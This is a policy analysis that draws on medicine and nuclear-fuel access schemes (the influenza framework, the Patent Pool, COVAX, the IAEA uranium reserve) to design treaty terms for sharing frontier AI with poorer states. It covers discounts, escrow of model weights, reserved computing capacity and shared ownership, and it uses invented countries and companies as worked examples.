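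WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million collected, more than 100 contracts signed and about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production secured. Only a minority of the contracts are with manufacturers. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* gives an older count of 93: 15 with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostic tests, and 76 with universities and research institutions, which do not have to provide any benefits.

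If the world's factories made a billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, 11% would be 110 million. At two doses each, that would protect 55 million people, enough for health workers in poorer countries but far short of their whole populations.

No company has yet had to deliver these doses, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. During the 2009 pandemic, Australia's government told the vaccine maker CSL to meet Australian needs before filling an American order. A contract between CSL and the WHO would not have cancelled that instruction. The PIP contracts bind only companies, so a home state can still stop a shipment, as Norland could stop Castell's service.

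The samples are also becoming less necessary, because a laboratory can build a virus from its published genetic sequence. The framework's contracts attach only to physical samples. WHO members amended the contract in 2019 so that some indirect uses of samples also require signing it, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), but this did not cover everyone who uses a sequence.

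### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

In May 2025 WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Under Article 12, in the text archived by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its output of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

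The agreement does not define "affordable". Indonesia proposed defining it as the verified cost of production plus a reasonable margin but left the percentage blank, according to South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries. The agreement also does little about export bans. In the text held by "The World and Japan" Database, governments only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary.

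None of this is in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex that sets out how the exchange will work. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). As of October, they had not even decided whether to leave influenza to the older framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round of talks in November, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

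The main dispute is about contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable duties from the start. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that regional groups from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean again asked for legal certainty in September 2026. Cullinan describes the EU as opposed to such contracts, but Buder notes that the EU's own model includes binding contracts. The disagreement is therefore mostly over how much the annex should fix in advance and when a user's duties should begin. The EU fears that heavy obligations at the research stage would slow science and drive companies to other sources.

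James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that control of pathogens gives governments much leverage over companies. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he says that a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that proving which sample or sequence it used may be impractical. He argues that governments should instead impose the duty to deliver when they authorise or buy the finished product.

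The history of Covid-19 supports Love's argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from that sequence within days. But a duty attached to sales works only if large markets impose it, because Moderna could ignore a condition that only Sorava imposed. The governments of those markets would be acting mainly for the benefit of other countries.

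### Patents and the Medicines Patent Pool

A patent lets a drug company stop others from making its product, but the company can also license them to make it. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, negotiates these licences and passes them on to generic manufacturers, which make cheaper versions of brand-name drugs. The licence lists the countries where they may sell and requires them to meet quality standards and, in some cases, pay a royalty. Several manufacturers then compete on price.

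The HIV drug dolutegravir is the pool's biggest success. ViiV Healthcare launched it in the United States in 2013 at a list price of about $14,000 a year and licensed it to the pool in 2014. By 2017 generic companies were offering a pill that combined it with two older drugs for about $75 a year, and by 2023 the price was below $45. The American price exaggerates the saving, because ViiV would have charged poor countries less anyway. Medicines Patent Pool's *From Innovation to Access* estimates that 26 million people in 129 countries now have access to a treatment that its licences made possible.

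Colombia is a better price comparison. ViiV's licence excluded it, along with other middle-income countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Colombia was paying roughly $1,200 a year per patient for dolutegravir when generic versions sold elsewhere for less than $50. In April 2024 it issued a compulsory licence, which allows others to make or import a patented drug without the owner's consent. World trade rules permit this, usually in return for a payment to the owner.

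The pool cannot force a company to join. Companies agree partly because they expect little profit in the poorest countries and want to avoid bad publicity, and partly because a government might issue a compulsory licence if they refuse. They have much less reason to include middle-income countries, where they can still charge high prices.

### Lenacapavir

Gilead Sciences bypassed the Medicines Patent Pool when it licensed lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months. It gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to sell the drug in 120 countries (Gilead, 2024). It signed the licences before it had applied anywhere for approval of the drug for HIV prevention. Gilead also planned to supply those countries at no profit until the generic manufacturers could meet demand.

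The generic HIV prevention shot costs about $40 a year, compared with an American list price above $28,000, according to Bloomberg's *Gates-Backed Effort to Widen Use of $40 HIV Prevention Shot* (2025). Outside support, as well as the licence, helped produce that price. UNAIDS (2025) reported that Unitaid and its partners gave the manufacturer Dr. Reddy's financial and technical help, while the Gates Foundation offered another manufacturer, Hetero, upfront funding and guaranteed sales volumes.

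The arrangement has worked quickly. The Access to Medicine Foundation expected generics to reach patients within three years of the trial results, compared with six years or more for similar medicines. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the US approved the Dr. Reddy's version only 16 months after Gilead's own product. According to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026), the first generic supplies have now reached Zambia, where demand far exceeded what Gilead could supply.

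But patients must also take four tablets when they start the injections. The 2025 deals capped the price of these tablets at $17, but a price cap does not oblige anyone to make them. Each patient needs them only once, so they are not very profitable. *Lenacapavir* (2026), by the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable, which questioned the companies in November, reports that one licensed manufacturer did not plan to produce the tablets and another was months from seeking approval. Gilead replied that supply was now the licensees' responsibility. Clinics could therefore have affordable injections in 2027 but be unable to give them to new patients.

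Gilead's licences also left out much of Latin America, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, where volunteers had taken part in its trials. In September 2026 Gilead agreed to sell to the region through the Pan American Health Organization. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) criticised the announcement for giving no price, quantities or delivery dates. Without those terms, a health ministry cannot budget for the drug or hold Gilead to a specific commitment.

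### Paying for vaccine before it exists

An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise a product once a company supplies one that meets set standards. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme.

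A company that joined promised to supply a set number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. It received an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of them. The subsidy depended on what share of the annual target of 200 million doses the company agreed to supply.

Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) each began by promising 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of the target, so each company could earn up to $225 million in subsidy. Over ten years, each would sell 300 million doses for $1.05 billion plus the subsidy, or $1.275 billion in total, an average of $4.25 a dose. Gavi guaranteed to buy only part of the first three years' supply, so the companies still risked lower demand later.

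In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the scheme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children, or about 450 million doses at three per child, and estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. They also found that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner on pneumococcal vaccine than on rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is useful evidence that the commitment helped, though the two vaccines differed in other ways. Supply still fell short in the early years, and some countries had to wait.

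Critics, including the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that donors had overpaid. Pfizer did not need Gavi's money to invent its vaccine. Its vaccine and GSK's were already close to approval when the contracts opened, and both companies expected large profits from rich countries. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply its own version for $2 a dose. At that price, 300 million doses would have cost $600 million, less than half the value of each of the first two contracts.

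The critics are right that the subsidy did little to speed up the original inventions. The $2 offer is weaker evidence of overpayment, because it came ten years later and children needed the vaccine in 2010. Donors were mainly paying for factory capacity, and they probably paid more than they had to because only two companies could supply the vaccine.

### COVAX and the queue for Covid-19 vaccine

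COVAX was a joint programme of Gavi, the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to buy Covid-19 vaccines for all countries and share them fairly. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million.

Rich countries ordered COVID-19 vaccines first. Campaigners calculated that by December 2020, countries with 14% of the world's people had bought 53% of the most promising vaccines, and Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population five times over. COVAX was still raising money when the United States and Britain signed their first contracts, and buyers that sign later usually receive their doses later.

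COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence for about $3 a dose. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports. The Serum Institute kept producing vaccine, but the doses stayed in India. By the end of June COVAX was about 190 million doses short, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to it until late November.

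Manufacturers also helped decide who got vaccines first. Moderna agreed in May 2021 to sell COVAX up to 500 million doses, but only 34 million were due that year. Johnson & Johnson sent Europe millions of doses bottled by Aspen, a South African company, while South Africa waited for most of its own order. South Africa had signed a contract waiving its right to restrict exports.

AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine at no profit during the pandemic. It kept the price low, but that did not give COVAX higher priority for deliveries.

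Paying in advance gave COVAX little protection either. Gavi paid Novavax about $700 million for doses it never received. The two sides went to arbitration and settled in 2024, when Novavax agreed to provide up to $475 million in cash and vaccine credits over several years. By then most countries no longer needed the doses.

### What gave each scheme its hold

| Scheme | Why companies took part | What they promised | Main weakness |
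|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | They needed virus samples | A percentage of output in a pandemic | Genetic sequences can replace samples, and nobody has tested delivery |
| Patent Pool | Small markets, reputation and the threat of compulsory licences | Permission for others to manufacture | Companies choose which countries to leave out |
| Pneumococcal commitment | Subsidy and some guaranteed sales | Fixed quantities at a capped price | Few suppliers, so donors paid more |
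| COVAX | Advance orders and goodwill | Doses at agreed prices | No priority over richer buyers or export bans |

The influenza framework has the best contracts on paper, because companies sign before an emergency and get something they want in return. The pneumococcal scheme has the best record of getting companies to deliver their own products to poor countries. The patent licences reduced prices the most, because new suppliers competed with one another. COVAX asked companies to put poor customers ahead of richer ones during a shortage, but didn't give them a strong enough reason to.

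All four schemes still depended on governments allowing exports from factories in their countries. India's export halt is the clearest case, but a government could also have ordered a maker of dolutegravir or pneumococcal vaccine to stop exporting.

### An equivalent for AI

Castell needs chips, electricity, sites for data centres and permission to sell. Sorava controls very little of this. Its promise not to train large models may spare Castell a future competitor, but Castell gains from that whether or not it serves Soravan hospitals. Sorava could refuse to share its medical records with AI developers, but this would be a weak threat because, as Love argues about pathogens, other countries have similar ones, and nobody could easily prove which records went into a model.

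Castell needs permission from Norland and the larger markets to sell there. They could copy the influenza framework by granting a licence only if Castell signs a contract reserving a percentage of its computing capacity for recipient states. If Castell ran its models on a million chips and reserved 10%, recipient states could use 100,000 chips even when paying customers wanted them all. The reservation would have to apply during shortages, since a company with spare capacity would probably sell it to them anyway.

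Patents offer less help with AI, because frontier AI companies rely mainly on secrecy. A patent application describes the invention, so a competent generic company can usually learn to make a drug once it has permission. If Sorava issued a compulsory licence for Castell's model, it would have permission to run the model but would still lack the weights. Colombia's remedy would therefore fail, and Sorava would lack one of the threats that lead drug companies to negotiate.

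Castell would have to hand over the weights voluntarily or under Norlandic law. Medicine access schemes have sometimes transferred more than patents. The Medicines Patent Pool helped 13 manufacturers in developing countries get training in the technology behind mRNA vaccines such as Moderna's, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes work under a licence from SD Biosensor, a South Korean maker of diagnostic tests. These transfers take years because staff must learn to run a factory, whereas copying a model takes hours and a company with suitable chips can start running it soon afterwards.

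A guaranteed purchase would be easier to copy, because Castell wants revenue as much as Pfizer does. But pneumococcal vaccine remained useful for all ten years of the contract, while an AI model can be out of date within a year. Donors would have to define what they were buying in a way that kept up with the technology, which would complicate the contract's terms on price and supply.

Hosted access differs from all four schemes because customers cannot store it. If a vaccine maker stops deliveries, a clinic can still use the doses in its refrigerator. A licensed drug factory can keep producing after the patent owner loses interest, as long as it has ingredients and a valid licence. When Castell ends hosted access, Soravan hospitals have no stock to use up and no other supplier.

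The closest equivalent to a licensed factory is an independent operator that holds a copy of Castell's weights and runs the model for a listed group of countries. The licence could bar the operator from serving richer markets, as Gilead's licences do. Sorava would be safest with an operator on its own territory, because India's export halt shows that a licensed factory abroad can keep running while its foreign customers get nothing.

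If someone stole model weights from the operator, the harm to Castell would be far greater than the sales a drug company loses when generic pills reach a richer country. Castell could therefore license models whose theft would do limited harm, but it should keep its most dangerous ones on its own computers. Sorava would have a dependable supply of the safer models and only revocable access to the rest.

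The licence should also cover later versions, or the operator would soon be running an obsolete model. Gilead (2026) widened its six lenacapavir licences in September while planning access to a once-yearly version of the drug. Castell would have to make that kind of decision several times a year, and judge each time whether the new model's weights were safe to hand over.

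## Pricing and guaranteeing access to AI

A vaccine contract can specify a number of doses, but Norland and Sorava would first have to agree on what to count in a contract for AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides what a country could receive into development resources, access to finished models, and money.

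### Chips, models or money

| What Sorava receives | Who must perform | Cost to the company | What could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources, such as chips, data and training for engineers | Chipmakers, cloud companies and the home state's licensing office | Little if Sorava pays full price, more if chips are scarce or a developer reveals its methods | The ability to build new models, including dangerous ones |
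| Access to models | The frontier company, or an operator with a copy of its weights | Computing capacity and lost sales | Misuse, which the company can cut off only while it keeps the weights |
| Money | The company or the home state's treasury | Cash | Nothing directly |

Development resources would make it easier for Sorava to break its promise not to train large models, because the chips that run a model can also train one. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could check what kind of work customers are doing on their chips. They also warn that one resource is of little use without the others. A country with few engineers can't do much with chips, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

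A government can keep a promise about resources on its own if it promises only to permit access to them. In November 2026 the US agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The US government only has to issue the licences. Qatar still has to find sellers and pay them, and the 300,000 figure is only a maximum. American companies could also operate two-thirds of the chips.

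Belfield describes two ways to provide access to models. Users in every member country could connect to one central service, or the developer could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt it and serve local users.

Money is the most flexible benefit, since Sorava could spend it on AI or on clinics. Norland could also pay it without Castell's help, by taxing AI profits and increasing foreign aid. But in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, so Sorava should not rely on an open-ended promise of aid. Sorava would also still have to buy its AI at whatever price Castell sets.

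### Four pricing rules and how to evade them

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose Castell's list price is $10 per million tokens and the treaty is meant to let Sorava pay $2.50.

The simplest rule is a 75% discount from the list price. Castell could evade it by doubling the list price to $20 and privately refunding half to its large customers. They would still pay $10, but Sorava would pay $5 instead of $2.50.

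Under a cost-plus rule, Sorava pays what the service costs Castell plus a fixed percentage margin. If the computing costs $2 per million tokens and the margin is 25%, the price is $2.50. But if Castell may also count $6 of research costs, the same formula gives $10 and Sorava gets no discount. A percentage margin also rewards waste, because every extra dollar of cost earns Castell another 25 cents. The treaty would have to exclude research costs from the price, as Article V of the NPT did, and let an auditor see the accounts.

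The main argument for tiered pricing is that flat prices are hardest to afford in poor countries. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income in the poorest countries. Software and streaming companies already charge less in poor countries because it increases their profits. Dennis and colleagues doubt that AI companies would cut prices much further, since some were losing money and may already have been charging below cost to win users. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees (under $5) a month, but with lower limits than the $20 plan.

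Customers in rich countries can also get the low price meant for Sorava, either by using a virtual private network to appear to be there or by buying tokens that a Soravan company resells. Castell could prevent much of this by selling at the low price only to named hospitals, schools and ministries. A small rise in national income could push Sorava into a higher tier and double its bill, so the treaty could phase in any increase over several years.

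A most-favoured-customer clause entitles Sorava to the lowest price Castell gives anyone. Castell could get around it by giving another customer free computing or staff time instead of a lower price. It might also stop giving discounts. Since 1991 American drug makers have had to give Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, roughly the best price they offer private buyers. The Congressional Budget Office found in 1996 that the average best discount for private buyers had fallen from more than 36% to 19% in three years.

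AI companies would probably demand exceptions to a clause requiring them to offer all participating governments the same price. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. A company would be unlikely to offer its own government that price if it then had to offer it to fifty others.

All four rules fail if Castell can retire the model named in the treaty or quietly serve Sorava a slower or weaker one. Castell could also cut the price per token but make each task cost more by using more tokens. A task that takes 1,000 tokens at $2.50 per million costs 0.25 cents. If a new model writes out more of its reasoning and uses 3,000 tokens at $2 per million, the price per token has fallen by 20%, but the task costs 0.6 cents, more than twice as much.

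The treaty should therefore guarantee access to the best model that Castell sells to the public in Norland, within 30 days of its release there and at the same speed. Inspectors could open ordinary accounts in both countries, run the same secret set of tasks on each, and compare the results and the cost per completed task. This would catch most substitutions, though Castell could still keep its best model for internal use or for a few private customers.

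### What the discount costs

Another invented company, Arkwell, can serve 100 trillion tokens a day. It reserves 5%, or 5 trillion, for recipient states at $2.50 per million tokens, against a list price of $10. That would give 100 million people 50,000 tokens a day each. If Arkwell could have sold all of those tokens at the list price, it forgoes $7.50 per million, or $37.5 million a day and about $13.7 billion a year.

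Arkwell, which is much bigger than Castell, would take in $365 billion a year if it sold all its capacity at the list price, and the reservation costs it 3.75% of that. If Castell could earn $20 billion a year by selling all its capacity at the list price, the same terms would cost it about $750 million a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the last two rows below, serving a million tokens costs Arkwell $1 in electricity and other running costs.

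| Change to the example | Cost to Arkwell per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37.5 million | $13.7 billion |
| Other customers really pay $6 on average, after discounts | $17.5 million | $6.4 billion |
| Arkwell reserves 1% instead of 5% | $7.5 million | $2.7 billion |
| The list price falls to $3 and the treaty price stays at $2.50 | $2.5 million | $0.9 billion |
| Half the reserved tokens would otherwise go unsold | $15 million | $5.5 billion |
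| All the reserved tokens would otherwise go unsold | A gain of $7.5 million | A gain of $2.7 billion |

Arkwell would happily sign in the last case. Recipients should worry about the fourth row, because a fixed price that looks generous at signing can soon be close to what everyone pays. They should ask for both a percentage discount and a maximum price.

Recipient states would already be paying Arkwell about $4.6 billion a year for the reserved tokens. Somebody else has to bear the $13.7 billion:

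- **Other customers:** Arkwell could spread the cost over its remaining 95 trillion tokens by charging about 39 cents more per million, or 4%. It would lose customers if its competitors had no similar duty.
- **Shareholders:** Norland could make the reservation a condition of Arkwell's licence and leave the company to absorb the cost.
- **Taxpayers:** Norland could pay the difference, but its parliament would have to approve the money every year.

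A licence condition for every frontier company in the treaty seems best, since none of them would then lose business to the others. If Norland does compensate Arkwell, it should base the payment on the average price customers pay. If that average is $6, using the list price would overpay Arkwell by $7.3 billion a year.

### Guarantees against interruption

A low price is useless to a hospital whose service has stopped. Sorava could ask for four kinds of protection.

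The first is reserved computing capacity on Soravan territory. This protects Sorava from being outbid by customers elsewhere in a shortage, but the chips are no help if Castell still holds the weights and stops the service. Sorava also needs permission to import the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian operator would therefore find it harder to build a reserve than an American company in Brazil.

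Another protection is to put weights in escrow, which means that an independent holder keeps a copy and releases it only in agreed circumstances. Business customers have long done this with ordinary software, so that they can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt. For Castell it could work like this:

1. Norland decides that a model is safe enough to hand over and issues an export licence for it in advance.
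2. Castell deposits the weights and the software needed to run them, and replaces them as Norland approves newer versions.
3. The holder encrypts the copy and splits the key among five institutions in different countries, any three of which can unlock it.
4. Engineers test the copy twice a year on the reserved chips in Sorava.
5. If Castell's service stops for more than a day, a neutral official confirms this and the institutions release the key to a Soravan operator.
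6. The operator deletes its copy when the service resumes.

Castell could not reliably check that the operator had deleted every copy. Norland would also refuse to deposit its most dangerous models, because releasing them during an emergency order would spread the models the order was meant to contain. Escrow therefore suits ordinary hospital and school software.

A compensation fund is easier for Castell to accept because the company keeps the model weights. Suppose a substitute service would cost each of fifty recipient states an extra $60 million a year. If five of them lose their service, the fund needs $300 million for a year. If Norland orders Castell to stop serving foreigners, all fifty lose service at once and the fund needs $3 billion. The June 2026 order cut off foreign users of two models in this way. A fund sized only for occasional commercial failures would run out of money,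 so Norland should have to cover the shortfall when its own order caused the loss.

Finally, Sorava could use several suppliers. Two American companies would protect it if one went bankrupt or raised its prices, but not if the American government issued an export order, so at least one supplier should come from a different home state. The smaller supplier must also have enough spare capacity to take over. If Sorava bought 80% of its service from Castell and Castell stopped supplying it, the other company would suddenly have to provide five times as much. Hospitals should practise the switch, because software built around one model may work badly with another.

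### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

Countries that buy nuclear fuel abroad have similar worries, and the IAEA has created a reserve for them. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains a British-led proposal for three levels of protection. Countries would rely first on the ordinary market. If politics disrupted it, they would turn to backup commitments by other suppliers, whose governments had promised to allow the sale. They would draw on the reserve, a physical stock of uranium, only as a last resort.

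The British proposal is for the middle level and covers both private and state-owned suppliers. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside the commercial contract. The supplier's government does not promise that the company will deliver, but it attaches the export licence and promises not to revoke it unless its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it to.

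The exceptions are wide, however, because a government can publish stricter standards after signing. The model agreement also lasts three years at most. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, notes that no court would penalise a supplier government that broke the agreement. Harvey thinks the agreement would still help, because the IAEA would have certified that the buyer was obeying the rules, so a refusal to supply would look purely political. Norland could give Sorava a stronger version of the agreement by applying only standards it had published before the contract began, and by agreeing to pay for a substitute if it still revoked the licence.

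The IAEA's own reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. That is enough for one full load of fuel for a typical large reactor, or three partial reloads (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). The world had around 440 power reactors in 2021. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010, but it was not full until December 2019.

Donors pledged $150 million to set up the reserve and run it until 2036, and none of the money comes from the IAEA's regular budget. The donors included the governments of the United States, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan, and the American investor Warren Buffett, who gave $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group.

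A country can obtain fuel only if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel in any other way;
- it has accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency has no unresolved concerns about them;
- the IAEA's director general confirms that it meets the conditions;
- it pays to restock the reserve and does not enrich the fuel further or pass it on without permission.

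The country does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium. Many developing countries had feared that a fuel bank would be a first step towards taking that right away. An official quoted by NTI said the bank is meant to make national enrichment seem unnecessary.

Nobody had requested uranium from the reserve when The Astana Times interviewed the plant's operator for *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This is weak evidence about whether the reserve works, because buyers may have had no serious supply interruption, and a reserve can reassure them without releasing anything. Delivery could also be slow. The first shipment into Kazakhstan took more than four weeks and went through Russia, and a factory would have to turn the uranium into fuel before a reactor could use it.

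Russia keeps a larger reserve of 120 tonnes of low enriched uranium in Siberia, which was worth about $250 million when the agreement was signed in 2010, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*. The IAEA's director general decides who may buy the uranium at the market price, but Russia has to hand it over.

An AI reserve should copy the fixed conditions and the neutral official, but it would need a different kind of stock. Uranium keeps for decades but is used up in a reactor. Model weights go out of date, but the same weights can serve any number of users, so the scarce part of an AI reserve would be the chips. If it held 10,000 chips at $40,000 each and replaced them every four years, they would cost $100 million a year before electricity and staff. The reserve could recover some of this by renting idle chips to researchers who agreed to give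 them up at an hour's notice. It would also have to start within hours, because a hospital's AI service would stop as soon as it was cut off, whereas a reactor can keep running on the fuel already loaded.

### What companies and Washington offer now

Existing offers contain few of these protections. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a programme offering to help foreign governments build data centres in their countries and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. It said it would coordinate with the US government, and it expected partner countries to invest in its wider network of data centres. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned an East African Innovation Lab in Nairobi to support local developers, as part of a $1 billion initiative for Kenya. In both cases the companies chose where to invest and what to offer. A country that gets such an offer can negotiate a contract, but other countries have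 no right to the same terms.

The American AI Exports Program is Washington's main channel for selling AI abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must generally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. Companies submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

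The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the companies can also get faster export reviews and referrals for government loans. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

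The benefits go mainly to the sellers. The department expressly does not guarantee an export licence or financing, even for a package it has chosen. Applicants have to explain who will own, operate and support the system, but they do not have to state a price or a minimum period of service. Sorava might get a better product and a quicker licence through the programme, but it would have to negotiate its own protection against a price rise or a cutoff. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) urged the administration not to use the programme merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A subsidy for countries that companies would otherwise ignore would answer that criticism, but the US Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

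Windfall pledges would share money instead. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Companies should find this promise easier to make while such profits are still unlikely. In the proposal's sample schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output and 1% on the next slice. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the $120 billion threshold, or $800 million. The rates then rise steeply, reaching 50% on profits above 10% of world output.

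A windfall pledge would do little for Sorava in the next few years, and the company could drop it before paying anything. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but Dennis and colleagues point out that this status does not require the company to give any profits away. A windfall pledge would need to be a binding contract that someone outside the company could enforce.

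### When a free model is only months behind

The value of all these promises depends on what Sorava could get without them. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the open-source community perhaps several months behind the frontier.

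A price discount on one company's model is worth less to a state that can do most of its work on a cheaper model. Suppose Sorava uses 16 trillion tokens a year. Buying them all from Castell would cost $160 million at the list price of $10 per million tokens, or $40 million at the treaty price of $2.50, so the discount would save $120 million a year. But if a cloud company offers a slightly older open model for $1 per million tokens, and this model is good enough for 90% of Sorava's work, Sorava could do that work for $14.4 million and buy only the remaining 1.6 trillion tokens from Castell. Those would cost $16 million at the list price or $4 million at the treaty price, so the discount would save only $12 million a year.

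This is a serious problem for the bargain, because Sorava is supposed to limit its own AI development in return. Sorava could even refuse the treaty, pay the list price for the hardest work, and spend $30.4 million in total, which is less than the $40 million it would pay to use Castell's model for everything.

A delay of a few months matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A school can teach algebra with last year's model, but if hackers have the newest model, a bank may need one just as good to defend itself. Foreign governments sought access to Anthropic's Mythos models for this reason. Norland should therefore offer early access for cyber defence and other urgent uses. It should also offer computing capacity, because open weights are free to download but not to run. A cheap subscription for everyday work would be a much smaller inducement.

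If a treaty also stopped companies from publishing new weights, the best open model might be two and a half years behind the frontier after two years, and Castell's service would be worth far more to Sorava. But much of that extra value would come from taking away Sorava's alternative, so Sorava should ask for a replacement, such as a permanent copy of a Castell model no more than a year behind the frontier, for use by its own licensed operator. Norland could exclude models with listed dangerous capabilities, but it would then have to supply a safer version of similar quality for hospitals and schools.

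## Changing who owns or runs the frontier companies

Discounts, escrow and compensation funds would all leave Castell in private hands. Governments could instead change who owns the company or who trains its models.

### Shares for investors everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping frontier companies private but letting people and governments around the world buy their shares. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. One country's investors might own up to 20% of a company. Some shares could carry ten or even a thousand votes each, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

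The home government would still regulate the company, but it would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries, which would make it harder to seize.

Bostrom argues that rival countries would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned. A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Bostrom offers this shared-ownership model tentatively, for comparison with others, and notes that the present situation already resembles it. Anthropic's listing in November increased the resemblance.

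Shares would give Sorava dividends but little voting power. Suppose Castell is worth $500 billion and fifty recipient states together buy 10% of its shares. The founders own another 10%, with ten votes per share, and other investors own the remaining 80%. If the states and other investors have one vote per share, the founders have 53% of the votes and the fifty states together have 5%. Each state has paid $1 billion, or 25 times Sorava's yearly bill.

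The shares would not protect Sorava from a price rise either. If Castell charged it an extra $360 million a year, Sorava's 0.2% stake would entitle it to at most $720,000 of the added profit.

If Castell were a Delaware public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, Sorava could also sue its directors for ignoring the company's public purpose. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough to bring such a case. But a public benefit corporation can still seek profit, so a court would be unlikely to order a particular price.

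Bostrom accepts that the home government might restrict sales abroad, and foreign shareholders could not overrule such an order. As a technical safeguard, he suggests that data centres keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages. Foreign governments could then punish a seizure by withholding their messages, but this would also shut down the service their own hospitals use.

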